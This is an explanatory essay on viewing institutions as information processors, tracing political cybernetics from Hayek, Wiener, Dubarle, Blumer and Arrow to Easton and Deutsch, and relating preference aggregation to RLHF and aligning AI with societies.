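# Institutions as information processors, from political cybernetics to aligning AI with societies

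## What it means to call a government an information processor

Political cybernetics is the attempt to understand government, and sometimes to build it, as a system that takes in signals, processes them and acts on the result. It borrows from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and, more controversially, societies. Scholars and engineers have worked on the idea since the 1940s, applying it to states, markets, publics and, in Chile's Project Cybersyn, the management of a national economy.

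The idea has a newer application in artificial intelligence (AI). Developers train AI models on many human judgements about which outputs are better. Where people disagree, the developer has to combine their judgements, much as an election combines votes. Old arguments about whether a government can steer by measuring what people want therefore bear on whether developers can use similar methods to align a model with a society, meaning that the model acts in keeping with what the society's members intend and value.

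An institution is a lasting set of rules, roles and offices through which a society decides, judges or coordinates. Courts, parliaments, markets and ministries are institutions.

### The thermostat and the ministry

In a feedback loop, a system measures the effect of its action and uses the measurement to correct the next one. *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, uses the stock example of household heating. On a morning when it is 50°F outside, someone turns the thermostat up to 65°F, which becomes the set point, the value that the system tries to reach or hold. A sensor measures the air temperature in the room. The controller compares the reading with the set point and, since the room is too cold, opens the furnace's gas valve. The furnace supplies heat faster than the walls and roof lose it, the temperature climbs slightly past 65°F,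 and the controller shuts the furnace off. When the reading drops a little below the set point, the cycle starts again, so the system can keep the room near 65°F without a weather forecast.

The same chapter quantifies the benefit using a simplified car. On a slope of 1 per cent, a cruise control that fixes the throttle for 65 miles per hour and ignores the speedometer lets the car slow by 5 miles per hour. With a controller that uses the speedometer reading, the car slows by only about a twentieth of a mile per hour. But correcting too strongly can make the system unstable, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeakers and the sound system squeals.

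The parts of the loop have rough equivalents in government.

| Part of the loop | House | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Thermometer in the thermostat | Official statistics, surveys, complaints |
| Set point | Temperature on the dial | A policy goal, such as a rate of unemployment |
| Comparison | Control logic of the thermostat | A ministry that checks the figures against the goal |
| Action | Gas valve and furnace | Laws, budgets, orders |
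| Disturbance | Cold weather, an open door | A bad harvest, a war abroad |

Some offices fit this scheme well. A central bank with an inflation target reads a price index, compares it with the target and moves the interest rate. Such offices can also fail in the same ways as simpler control systems. A thermostat near a fireplace can leave a person in another room cold, and a national average can hide a depressed region. The textbook also retells a story about a worker in a nitroglycerin factory who had orders to keep a temperature reading below 300 degrees. The supervisor found him holding the thermometer under a cold tap while the batch overheated. Officials whose careers depend on a statistic can likewise improve the number without fixing the problem it measures.

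A government's set point is much harder to identify than that of a household thermostat, which somebody sets with a dial. Mueller, in *Control*, an essay by a political economist on digital technology and governance, accepts that a single organisation is supposed to have a well-specified objective but argues that a society has none, because it consists of many people and organisations with different purposes. Even one agency may lack an agreed goal. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, an essay on AI and older institutions, gives the example of the United States' Work Projects Administration, which had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving the unemployed immediate help. With more accurate figures, its managers would have known what each choice sacrificed, but they would still have had to decide how much of one aim to give up for the other.

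Society also has no single steersman, as Mueller points out, and the people a government steers can resist a policy, organise against it or change their behaviour because they know what the government is measuring. In a democracy, they are also supposed to help set the government's goals.

### Three different claims

Someone who calls a government an information processor may mean only that institutions carry and process information. They may instead mean that this is all one needs to know about institutions, or that better signal processing could improve or replace them. People often switch between these claims without noticing.

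Institutions plainly process information. *Social Media as Windows on the Social Life of the Mind* (2007) describes market economies, bureaucracies, scientific disciplines and democracies as carrying out computations that no one can locate in the mind of any single member. Prices are the usual example. When frost in a coffee-growing region raises the price of coffee, people on another continent buy less of it without hearing about the frost. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay follows Herbert Simon, who worked on both public administration and early AI, in attributing such arrangements to the limits of individual minds. Nobody can grasp a society of millions in detail, so institutions work with simplified pictures of it, such as prices, census categories and opinion polls. *AI as Governance* also describes markets, bureaucracy and democracy as systems that make complex human relations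 tractable but lose some information in the process.

This view of institutions is useful because particular people bear the losses when information is discarded. According to the Knight essay, merchants in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers could trade it without inspecting every load. The grades also let grain elevator owners blend good grain with poorer grain until the mixture just qualified for a more lucrative grade. Farmers felt robbed but had trouble explaining how, since the scheme looked purely technical. Asking which details the grades left out, and who gained from the omission, goes a long way toward an explanation.

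Harari (2018), in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, comes close to the much stronger claim that governments are nothing more than information processors. Harari writes that the conflict between democracy and dictatorship, which people think of as one between ethical systems, "is actually a conflict between two different data-processing systems". Democracy spreads information and decisions across many people and institutions, while dictatorship concentrates them. Concentration was inefficient with twentieth-century technology, which Harari gives as one reason the Soviet Union made worse decisions than the United States, but AI may now reverse the advantage. This may be the right account of why one kind of state outperforms another, but it cannot explain why anyone should mind if dictatorships win. When Harari warns in the same essay that AI could erode liberty and equality, the warning relies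 on ethical standards that come from outside the comparison of data-processing systems. The Knight essay takes the narrower position that producing simplified pictures is an important part of what large institutions do, but not all of it.

Farrell and Han (2025), in *AI and Democratic Publics*, describe a growing body of research on using AI to improve, or even replace, the democratic institutions that aggregate opinions. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) is a current example. Few voters like every policy in a party's fixed bundle. Language models, the AI systems that produce text, could instead estimate a personal bundle for each citizen. The paper also warns that such systems are open to capture and manipulation, and that designers must take these risks seriously before any real use. Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, goes further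 and expects "AI as governments", with machines replacing existing institutions, according to press coverage that the Knight essay cites.

The case for modest improvements is good. The branches of the United States armed services use different terms for the same things, sometimes with serious consequences. According to the Knight essay, language models are very well suited to translating between them. The essay suggests they are less well suited to summarising public comments on proposed rules, because they pick out broad patterns well but miss the rare, unexpected comment that may matter most. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues that researchers should stop designing new decision procedures and instead use language models to help citizens navigate online information.

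One can accept that institutions process information and reject the other ideas in this family. One can also improve a census without believing that a state is nothing more than its data. But a better information processor can replace an institution without loss only if processing information was all the institution did, or all that mattered about it.

### What else institutions do

A computer program that correctly predicted every sentence a criminal court handed down would match the court's outputs without having sentenced anyone. Ceresa and Ceresa (2026) make a related point in *The Democratic Ontology Deficit* about the words "I sentence you to ten years". The force of these words depends on who speaks them, under what authority, to whom and with what consequence, so no prison will act on them if they appear in a forum post.

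Several functions of institutions are hard to see if one looks only at the flow of signals:

- They settle who has authority. A judge, a teacher and a city supervisor each act from a role that carries particular powers and duties, and the role decides whether others must take what they say as a ruling or may treat it as an opinion.
- They give reasons. A court that explains a judgment gives the losing side something to examine and dispute, which a bare result does not.
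- They bind officials. An accurate reading of public opinion obliges no minister to do anything. Mueller asks what rules would turn citizens' signals into law, and how far the results would bind those in office.
- They allow appeal. Someone whom a decision has wronged can take the case to another body with the power to overturn it.
- They shape what people want and keep the losers involved. Farrell and Han argue that people form their political preferences within families, parties and movements, and do not bring them ready-made to a count. The losers of an election also need some reasonable prospect of winning later, or they have little reason to go on playing by the rules.

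Much of this bears on legitimacy, the standing of a decision that gives people reason to accept it even when they disagree with it.

A diagram of who sends what to whom does not explain why a court's ruling obliges the people it goes against. Explaining that requires knowing what gives the court the right to decide. Defenders of the information-processing view can fairly point out that reasons are messages, that appeals detect and correct errors, and that a constitution can be read as a set of rules about whose signals count. Including appeals would improve a model of a court, but it would not explain the court's authority.

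### From people's choices to a model's behaviour

A preference signal is any recorded choice, rating or vote that someone treats as evidence of what a person wants. Examples include ballots, clicks, star ratings and choices between two chatbot answers. Inferring the preference from the signal requires assumptions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists those behind AI training: that each person has a preference about the output in question, that the task captures it, and that combining the responses recovers the true signal when people disagree. These assumptions hold to different degrees. Someone with a settled view may report it accurately, while someone without one may pick an answer because the form requires it.

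Preference aggregation means combining many people's preferences into one ranking, score or decision by a fixed rule. In the basic form described in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), the rule takes each person's ordering of the alternatives and returns a winner. The choice of rule can change the result. Suppose nine residents are choosing between a pool, a library and a park. Four rank them pool, park, library; three rank them library, park, pool; and two rank them park, library, pool. If only first choices count, the pool wins with four votes. If the rule compares the options two at a time, the park wins, beating the pool by five to four and the library by six to three. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of such rules and the properties each one has or lacks, such as resistance to tactical voting.

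Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce the outputs that people's comparisons or ratings favour. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls it the dominant method of its kind. It starts from a language model that has learned to predict text from a huge body of human writing and tends to reproduce the harmful patterns in that writing along with the useful ones. The model produces two answers to the same request, and a worker, called an annotator, picks the better one. From many such choices, the developer fits a second model, called a reward model, that tends to give higher scores to the answers annotators preferred. The reward model can also score answers that no annotator has seen. The language model then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, usually with a penalty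 for drifting too far from the original model. Some related methods skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons.

If annotators share a standard and differ only through carelessness, the reward model estimates that standard. If they really disagree, it has to combine their conflicting views into a single score for each answer. For example, most annotators might like a blunt answer to a medical question while a sizeable minority wants a gentler one. How much the minority's view counts then depends on the fitting procedure. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, conclude that in such cases reward modelling is a form of preference aggregation that hides how the conflict was resolved. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) agrees that pooling comparisons from many people does not uncover a neutral "human preference".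 The score depends partly on which comparisons the developer sampled and on the formula used to fit them.

The older criticisms can be used to test the parallel between political cybernetics and RLHF. Annotators' comparisons take the place of citizens' signals, a fitting procedure takes the place of the rule that combines them, and a model takes the place of the government that acts on the result. RLHF also appears to supply the missing set point, since the reward model builds a goal out of people's choices. Some recent thermostats do this on a small scale, learning the temperature a household wants from its habits. This is convenient for a single occupant, but when several occupants disagree, the thermostat still has to settle on a temperature, using a method that somebody chose.

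The parallel also assumes that annotators are in something like the position of citizens. Whether they are depends on what their judgements are for, and Coyne distinguishes several possibilities. Annotators may extend the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge, in which case the designers can overrule them at will. They may provide evidence about facts or a community's beliefs. Or they may have authority of their own, as a kind of small legislature whose decisions give developers a reason to act even when the developers disagree. Coyne thinks this last role requires a random or representative group of annotators, and probably also the developers' consent, which is seldom explicit. A company that checks its annotators against an answer key written by its designers is treating them as staff who apply the designers' views.

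## Society as a communication system, 1945 to 1951

Scholars in the 1940s were already arguing over whose signals should count and what rule should combine them. Some of the strongest doubts about steering a society by its signals came from people who themselves thought of society as a system of messages. The economist Friedrich Hayek used an account of signals to argue against central planning. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, warned his friends not to expect it to cure society's troubles.

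### Knowledge that no planner holds

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argues that the real problem an economy has to solve is how to use knowledge that no one possesses as a whole. Each person knows only a little about the available resources, techniques and preferences, and that knowledge is often incomplete and in conflict with what other people believe. If somebody knew all of it, finding the best use of the resources would be a matter of logic, for which economists had already worked out the mathematics.

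Hayek argues that an economy depends not only on scientific knowledge but also on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as the fact that a certain machine is idle this week. He grants that well-chosen experts may have the best scientific knowledge. His examples of people with the other kind include the shipper who makes a living by filling the empty or half-empty journeys of tramp steamers, and the estate agent who knows about little except temporary opportunities. Such people can use what they know only if they make the decision themselves or take an active part in it.

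A planning office could ask them all to report, but it would have to receive the reports as statistics. To compile statistics, an official lumps together things that differ in location, quality and other details, much as the Chicago merchants did with grain, and a particular decision may depend on those details. Hayek adds that totals look steadier than the activity they summarize. Goods keep flowing because people make new arrangements every day, with one supplier stepping in at once when another fails to deliver. A planner who sees only the steady total may conclude that few decisions are needed.

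Hayek concludes that the "man on the spot" has to decide. But that person knows very little about the rest of the economy, and Hayek argues that he can learn what he needs from prices. Suppose a new use for tin appears somewhere, or a mine closes. Either way, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Manufacturers who use tin economise on it, and most of them neither know nor need to know which event happened. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices also rise, and the adjustment spreads to the substitutes for those substitutes and to everything made from any of them. Tens of thousands of people use less tin without an order from anyone. Hayek considers it "more than a metaphor" to call the price system a system of telecommunications, in which producers watch a few pointers as an engineer watches dials.

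Hayek's case against central planning is an argument about information processing. He compares a market with a planning board by how fully each uses the knowledge people already have. He judges the market better because it transmits very little information, and only to the people concerned. Unlike a thermostat, it works without a central controller or a set point for the whole economy.

Hayek wrote the essay partly to rebut Oskar Lange, an economist who favoured a planned economy. Lange had suggested that a planning board could set prices itself, raising them when goods ran short and lowering them when goods piled up. Because both men relied on prices as signals, Hayek could describe their remaining dispute as intellectual rather than political. His reply to the economist Joseph Schumpeter shows what he thought was still at stake. Schumpeter had argued that when consumers value goods, they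 also value the machines and materials used to make them. Hayek answered that the value of the machines and materials follows from the value of the goods only for someone who also knows all the conditions of supply. A planner with a faster calculator would still lack those facts, although people continue to dispute whether modern computing changes this.

Hayek's tin example is persuasive about scarcity, though he acknowledges that the adjustments are probably never perfect and that the system works less well as prices become rigid. The example is less persuasive about need, because prices reflect what people want only to the extent that they can pay. If a clinic has no money, even an urgent need for tinned food does not affect the price of tin.

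In *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener attacked the idea that free competition keeps an economy stable. He thought such an economy lacked homeostasis, the ability of a living body to hold its temperature and chemistry roughly constant. He relied on the theory of games that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had recently developed. When many players compete, they gain by forming coalitions, but these seldom settle into one pattern because somebody can usually do better by betraying the others. Wiener thought booms, slumps and wars looked much more like this than like the steady regulation of a thermostat.

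The two arguments conflict less than they appear to. Hayek claims that people respond to a shortage of tin in the right direction, while Wiener denies that the economy as a whole stabilises. People can economise on tin even during a slump. Wiener's reasoning also applies better to a few large dealers who can conspire than to thousands of tin users who have never met.

### Why Wiener doubted a science of society

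During the Second World War, Wiener had worked on predicting aircraft movements for anti-aircraft guns. From 1946 he attended meetings in New York, sponsored by the Macy Foundation, on feedback in machines, bodies and societies. Engineers and physiologists met there with social scientists, including the anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead, who urged him to devote much of his energy to the social side of cybernetics.

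Wiener agreed with them about the theory. He wrote that a society is an organisation held together by communication, and that feedback plays an important part in it. Wiener (1950) went further in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a book for general readers that he revised in 1954, saying that society "can only be understood" through its messages and its means of communication. He classed control with communication because an order is a message, and whoever gives it needs messages back to know that others have understood and obeyed it. In the first edition he also protested against organisations in which all the orders come from above and nothing returns, an ideal he attributed to many fascists and to strong men in business and government.

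But Wiener did not share his friends' hope that the theory would soon do much practical good. One reason was that good statistics require long runs of data gathered under roughly constant conditions, and social conditions change too quickly to provide them. Wiener saw little use in pooling figures for the steel industry from before and after the Bessemer process, which transformed steelmaking, or for rubber from before and after the rise of the car. A longer series gathered under changing conditions only appears to provide more evidence. He compared it to a wider lens made of uneven glass, which gives no sharper an image.

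Wiener's other main reason was that observers disturb what they observe. Astronomers cannot move a star, and physicists, who do disturb individual atoms, are usually interested only in the average behaviour of enormous numbers of them. Social scientists have neither advantage, since they study people who live on the same scale as they do and notice them. Wiener doubted that any community was quite the same after anthropologists had investigated it. Missionaries who wrote down an unfamiliar language had sometimes turned their own misunderstandings into its rules, and an investigation of the stock market was likely to upset it. He concluded that social science would never be accurate to more than a few decimal places, and that people would have to leave much of the subject to historians and their narratives.

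The first of these doubts weakens the case for forecasting more than the case for feedback. A government might correct its errors as they appear, as a thermostat does, without a century of consistent figures. But the thermostat's designer has to know that opening the gas valve heats the room. A government that cannot tell whether a tax cut will raise or lower employment under new conditions may make each error worse by trying to correct it. Geyer and van der Zouwen (1994), in *Norbert Wiener and the Social Sciences*, discuss sociologists and political scientists whom Wiener's ideas inspired despite his reservations. The political scientist Karl Deutsch later tried to answer those reservations.

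Wiener also doubted that the people with power over society's channels of communication would let those channels correct anything. In a village, he thought, neighbours can usually restrain someone who keeps taking advantage of them, because everyone knows and has to go on living with everyone else. A large society depends on newspapers, radio, schools and publishers. These are expensive to run, so owners drop the less profitable ones, the rich control the rest, and people who want power try to gain control of them. Wiener considered control of the means of communication the most important force stopping a large society from regulating itself. He called the state "stupider than most of its components". He answered those who hoped that better social science would fix this with the fable of the mice who agree that someone should hang a bell on the cat. Somebody would have to take power away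 from the ruthless, he argued, and nobody could guarantee that they would not get it back.

### Dubarle's governing machine

Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and philosopher, imagined bolder uses for cybernetics. The Paris newspaper *Le Monde* printed his review of Wiener's book on 28 December 1948, weeks after the book came out. Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021), a pamphlet by French critics of technology, reprints the review in full. Dubarle wondered whether a machine could collect information about production and markets, then predict what was most likely to happen next, given people's average psychology and the measures open to the government. A larger version might cover every political decision of a state, or of a single world government. He called it the *machine à gouverner*, the governing machine.

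Such a machine would have to deal in probabilities, because data on human affairs are inexact, but Dubarle did not think this made it impossible. Anti-aircraft equipment already estimated where a pilot who knew he was under fire would probably be a few moments later. Engineers could already conceive of a machine that chose its moves well enough to play a decent game of chess. Dubarle compared government to a game with many players and incomplete rules. A state that owned the machine would be the shrewdest player in every such game. It could leave everyone else to choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with its plan, without using any violence from outside the game.

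Dubarle thought that the machine was still some way off, "perhaps fortunately". It would need to gather and process an enormous amount of information quickly. A deeper difficulty was that people react to the results so far, sometimes very fast, and so change the rules while they play. His example was the recent American presidential election, in which George Gallup's polling organisation had failed to predict Harry Truman's victory.

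Dubarle could see only two conditions that would keep the predictions stable. Either most of the players would have to be largely unaware of what was going on, in which case the skilled players could exploit them and might deliberately keep them unaware, or the players would have to be willing to leave decisions to a few privileged leaders. This goes further than Wiener's point about observers, because if Dubarle was right, a ruler who wants reliable forecasts has a motive to keep the public ignorant or docile. *La machine à gouverner* (Triclot, 2010) accordingly treats Dubarle's review as a dystopia from the birth of computing.

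Dubarle presented the two conditions as a hard lesson of mathematics, but the review does not prove them. Some kinds of steering also work better when people know they are being steered. A central bank announces its inflation target partly because employers and unions who expect 2 per cent inflation tend to agree on wages that help produce it. Dubarle's argument is stronger where the government and the people it steers want different things, because people who see what the government is trying to do then have good reason to frustrate it.

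Wiener quoted the review at length and agreed that cybernetics needed anthropologists and philosophers. But he did not fear that the machine would take control of humanity on its own, because it was still far too crude to cope with the range of things people might do. His main worry, which did not depend on this limitation, was that a group of people could use such machines, helpless by themselves, to increase its control over everyone else. Political leaders could even govern without the hardware, using techniques "as narrow and indifferent to human possibility" as if they had been conceived mechanically. He thought both sides in the Cold War were already making policy roughly this way. He also regarded bureaus, armies and corporations as machines of flesh and blood whenever they used people as cogs and levers.

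Wiener also warned against handing decisions to machines without first settling what one wants. He complained that Americans had plenty of "know-how" and very little "know-what". He retold the story of a father who wishes on a magic monkey's paw for a hundred pounds and receives the money as compensation for his son's death at work. A decision machine that cannot learn will follow its instructions just as literally. One that can learn is not bound to make the decisions its owners would have made, or even ones they would accept. Wiener wanted people to examine the principles a machine acts on before letting it decide how they should behave.

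### What an opinion poll counts

The polls that Dubarle mentioned were then little more than a decade old. *A Gold Mine and a Tool for Democracy* (Igo, 2006) describes how the pollsters Gallup, Elmo Roper and Archibald Crossley made their names in the 1936 presidential election. The *Literary Digest*, a magazine that polled millions of Americans by post, predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would lose. The three pollsters used far smaller samples and correctly predicted that he would win. By 1940 an estimated 8 million people were receiving Gallup's newspaper reports on public opinion. Gallup promised a "continuous chart" of ordinary people's opinions, which is close to what a controller needs from a sensor.

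In a 1948 article reprinted in *Symbolic Interactionism* (Blumer, 1969), the sociologist Herbert Blumer argued that opinion polls measured the wrong thing. He was willing to assume that everyone in the sample gave a valid answer, but he objected to adding up the answers with equal weights, as though society were just a collection of separate individuals.

Blumer pointed out that societies consist largely of groups that act together, such as companies, unions, trade associations and farmers' organisations. Their leaders take positions on behalf of members who may agree, half agree or hardly care. The groups clash in public, and write to, lobby and visit the legislators and officials who have to decide. These decision-makers weigh each view by its backing. For Blumer, the public opinion that affects what a society does is the pattern of views that reaches them in this way, and individuals and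 groups differ greatly in their influence on it.

If a poll finds 60 per cent of the public against a farm subsidy, a senator would still want to know whether the opponents care enough to act, whether anyone has organised them, and whether they will remember the vote next year, none of which the poll measures. It does not even show whether a respondent has the standing of an archbishop or of an itinerant labourer, to use Blumer's example. Recording age, sex, income and education helps little, because these seldom show what part someone plays in forming opinion on a particular issue.

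Blumer accepted the obvious defence of polling, that it could predict elections, but denied that this justified polling in general. A sample of equally weighted individuals is the right tool for predicting an election because separate individuals cast ballots of equal weight. That does not make it the right tool for the months between elections, when some people's actions carry more weight than others'.

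Blumer's article came out in October 1948. A few weeks later the leading pollsters wrongly predicted that Thomas Dewey would beat Truman. According to AAPOR's *Proceedings of the American Association for Public Opinion Research* (1949), it was still too early to estimate the damage when opinion researchers held their first full meeting after the election, in June 1949. Glazer (1951), in *The Study of Man*, observed that the failure had driven polls from their favoured places in the newspapers, but still judged modern polling much sturdier than the older straw polls. The failure embarrassed the pollsters but did little to support Blumer's case, because he thought their method was suitable for elections. For the same reason, more accurate election forecasts would not have answered him.

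Gallup and Roper had a more interesting general defence of polls, though they did not make it in reply to Blumer. They saw the unequal influence he described as the problem with politics. Igo quotes Gallup's complaint that pressure groups and political machines were "minorities representing themselves as the majority". A poll would let legislators hear from everyone else. Roper called polls "democracy's auxiliary ballot box" and claimed that they could be more democratic than elections because they included people who never voted.

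Blumer anticipated this kind of argument and called it a "normative plea". He was right that someone who says public opinion ought to be an equal count of individuals is proposing a reform, and has not shown that polls measure public opinion as it now works. But his own description does not show that officials ought to defer to whoever is best organised, and he did not claim that it did. He thought the reform a poor one because a referendum of the whole public would include many people who were indifferent to the question, and he preferred to rouse and organise those who had an interest in it. He did allow that polls might serve as a "corrective supplement", which puts him closer to the defenders of polls than his tone suggests. A poll can show that a union leader who speaks for a million members has misjudged what they think, even if it cannot show how hard they would fight.

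The way pollsters worked weakened their democratic claims. According to Igo, assumptions about the civic capacities of women, workers, immigrants and African Americans influenced whom pollsters sought out and how they portrayed the public, and commercial pressures discouraged some improvements in method. Wiener distrusted polling and listed "straw votes, opinion samplings" among the tools for finding out how to sell people a brand of cigarettes or a candidate. In 2007, Arnold found scholars still divided over how to define public opinion. Some treated it as the sum of individual views, while others looked for it in reasoned public discussion.

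### Three voters and a cycle

Even if everyone's opinion should count equally, as Gallup believed, somebody still has to choose a rule for combining the opinions. The American economist Kenneth Arrow examined all possible rules of a certain kind in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the book that founded modern social choice theory.

Arrow started from a puzzle that the Marquis de Condorcet had described in the eighteenth century. In a simple example, three members of a town council can fund only one project.

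| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Clinic | School | Road |
| Ben | School | Road | Clinic |
| Carla | Road | Clinic | School |

Ana and Carla prefer the clinic to the school, so the clinic wins that vote by two to one. Ana and Ben prefer the school to the road, so the school beats the road. But Ben and Carla prefer the road to the clinic, so the road beats the clinic. Each councillor's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. If the council votes on two projects and then puts the winner against the third, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide which project is chosen. The road wins if the first vote is between the clinic and the school, the clinic wins if it is between the school and the road, and the school wins if it is between the road and the clinic.

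Arrow asked whether some cleverer rule could avoid this. The rule was to take each person's ranking of the options and return a ranking for society, with ties allowed but no cycles. In the form that has become standard, which Arrow simplified in a later edition, he required four things of it:

- It works for every combination of rankings that people might have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, society does too.
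- Society's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on where they place a third.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose every preference becomes society's preference whatever the others want.

The theorem is that no rule meets all four conditions when there are at least three options and a finite number of voters greater than one.

A well-known proof reuses the councillors' rankings. A group is decisive if society must prefer one option to another whenever all the group's members do. The second condition makes the whole electorate decisive. Any decisive group with two or more members can be split into two parts. Suppose everyone in the first part has Ana's ranking, everyone in the second has Ben's, and everyone outside the group has Carla's. Both parts prefer the school to the road, so society must as well.

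If society ranks the clinic above the road, the first part has prevailed over everyone else, because only people with Ana's ranking prefer the clinic to the road. Otherwise, the road is at least level with the clinic, and since the school is above the road, the school must be above the clinic. Only people with Ben's ranking want that, so the second part has prevailed. Either way, a smaller group has prevailed over everyone else on one pair of options. A further step, which uses the second and third conditions, shows that such a group is decisive on every pair. Repeating the split shrinks the decisive group to one person, who is a dictator.

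The fourth condition is much weaker than the equality that Gallup wanted. A rule could give an archbishop a thousand votes and a labourer one and still have no dictator, as long as others could sometimes outvote the archbishop. Weighting groups by their influence, as Blumer's officials do, therefore does not avoid the theorem.

The theorem shows that no rule can satisfy the conditions for all possible combinations of rankings. Many actual combinations cause no trouble, so it does not show that democracy is impossible or that every vote is arbitrary. The nine residents who disagreed about a pool, a library and a park had a consistent majority ranking, with the park first, the library second and the pool third. Cycles also cannot arise among an odd number of voters if the options lie along a single line, such as low, medium and high spending, and each voter likes an option less the further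 it is from their favourite. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the middle voter's favourite then beats every alternative.

Another way out is to give up the third condition. Suppose each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. Three voters rank the clinic first, the school second and the road third, while two rank the school first, the road second and the clinic third. The school wins with seven points to the clinic's six. If the last two voters now move the road from second place to third, the clinic wins by eight to seven, although nobody has changed their mind about the clinic and the school. Some people find this intolerable, since voters can help a favourite by misranking an option that has no chance of winning. Others think a third option's position is useful evidence of how strongly someone prefers the first to the second.

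Evidence about how strongly people prefer each option may offer a deeper way around Arrow's impossibility result. Arrow's rules use only people's rankings of the options. He deliberately left out the size of their gains and losses because he saw no meaningful way to compare one person's welfare with another's. Suppose the council could measure how much each project would benefit each member.

| | Clinic | School | Road |
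|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Carla | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 18 | 19 | 12 |

These figures fit the rankings that produced the cycle, yet the totals put the school first, the clinic second and the road last. With a common scale of welfare, adding up the figures satisfies the natural counterparts of all four conditions. But the result depends on the scale. If one of Ben's points is worth only half of one of Ana's, the school's total drops to 14 and the clinic wins. Halving Ben's numbers changes neither his ranking nor the relative size of the gaps between his options, so nothing Ben knows about his own preferences can show which scale is right. Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, proved in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds when we measure how strongly each person feels, unless we can also compare those strengths between people.

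Sen thought that people can often make such comparisons, at least roughly. A hospital that treats the worst injured first is making one, and so is a government that taxes the rich to feed the hungry. Both rely on facts about health, income and hardship. A ballot that only ranks the options contains no such facts, and neither does an annotator's choice between two AI answers.

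## Political science models government as a control system, 1953 to 1975

Arrow's theorem concerns one step in politics, where a rule combines many people's rankings into one. In the 1950s and 1960s, political scientists in the United States also tried to model the steps before and after it, in which people's wants reach officials and news of what officials did returns to the public. David Easton of the University of Chicago outlined the whole loop. Karl Deutsch, who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and then at Yale, asked what makes such a system steer well or badly. A New York company called Simulmatics built a computer model of the American electorate and offered its results to the Democrats.

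### Easton's circuit

Easton wanted a definition of politics that would fit a chiefdom as well as a modern republic. He defined a political system as the interactions "through which values are authoritatively allocated for a society" (quoted in Rasmussen, 1970, *Some Comments on the Concept of the Political System*). Values here are things that people value, such as money, land, rights and honours. An allocation is authoritative when the people it affects think that they must or ought to obey it, whether out of conviction, habit or fear. It can therefore be authoritative without being legitimate. For example, a curfew that an occupying army enforces is authoritative if people feel they have to stay indoors.

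If heating becomes so expensive that many pensioners cannot keep warm, they will want help. In Easton's model, that want has no effect on the government until somebody turns it into a demand by asking the authorities to act. *A systems analysis of political life* (1965), the full statement of the model, devotes seven chapters to demands. Many wants never become demands, because people think the matter is none of the government's business or have no organisation to speak for them. Parties and pressure groups merge or drop many of the demands that are made, so officials face a manageable number.

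Officials also need support, which includes votes, taxes and ordinary obedience. Easton distinguished three kinds of support, for the authorities (the people in office), the regime (the basic rules of government) and the political community (the group of people who share a government). A Scottish voter might want the prime minister to resign but approve of parliamentary government, and also want Scotland to leave the United Kingdom.

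Demands and support are the inputs. The authorities convert them into outputs, which are binding decisions and the actions that carry them out. In the example, parliament votes for a fuel allowance and raises a tax to pay for it. The allowance warms some homes and misses others, and the tax annoys the people who pay it. The authorities learn of these effects through new demands and a rise or fall in support, and the process repeats.

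Too many demands or too little support puts the system under stress. But a government can disappoint people for a while without collapsing, because they have some general attachment to it that does not depend on its latest decision. Easton thought much of this attachment forms in childhood. *An Approach to the Analysis of Political Systems* (Easton 1957) mentions a study of children's political attitudes that he had begun with two Chicago colleagues. In the same article, he calls the model "a mere orientation to the problem of theory", because he thought very little in social science counted as theory in the strict sense.

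Easton wanted to explain how a society goes on making decisions that most of its members treat as binding, despite everything that might stop it. His circuit has no policy goal comparable to the temperature a thermostat holds, and it would work the same way for a government that cut pensions.

### Deutsch on steering and learning

Deutsch had led anti-Nazi groups as a student in Prague and settled in the United States after the Munich agreement of 1938. At MIT he became a close friend of Wiener. According to *Butterflies, networks, and golems* (Der Derian, 2011), the two met regularly at Deutsch's home through the 1940s and 1950s to talk about everything from physics to metaphysics. In *The Nerves of Government* (1963), Deutsch proposed that scholars think of government somewhat less as a matter of power and somewhat more as a matter of steering, which depends on communication.

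Deutsch compared the channels that carry messages through a government to nerves. An organisation that steers itself needs information about the outside world, information about its own condition, and a memory that lets it recall and recombine past experience. If any of these fails, it loses control of its direction. A government that hears only from its own officials will repeat old responses in new conditions, and one with no memory will change course with every headline. Deutsch later applied the idea to nationalism. In a passage that Alker quotes in *The Power of Networks*, he called a nationalism extreme to the extent that "urgent and relevant messages from reality" lose out to messages that suit its ideology.

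Memory also depends on openness. Taylor and Russett (2020), in *Karl W. Deutsch*, quote a speech introducing his book, in which Deutsch said that "memory cannot use that which has not been experienced". Kattel, in *How Do Governments Learn?*, describes a more recent way that governments lose memory: when consultants do their analysis, the state does not get better at doing it.

Deutsch used "learning" to mean a lasting change inside an organisation that makes it respond differently to the same message. A finance ministry learns in this sense if a bank failure leads it to set up an inspectorate, so that it treats the next warning as urgent. He also wanted governments to be able to change their goals and invent policies, which a thermostat cannot do.

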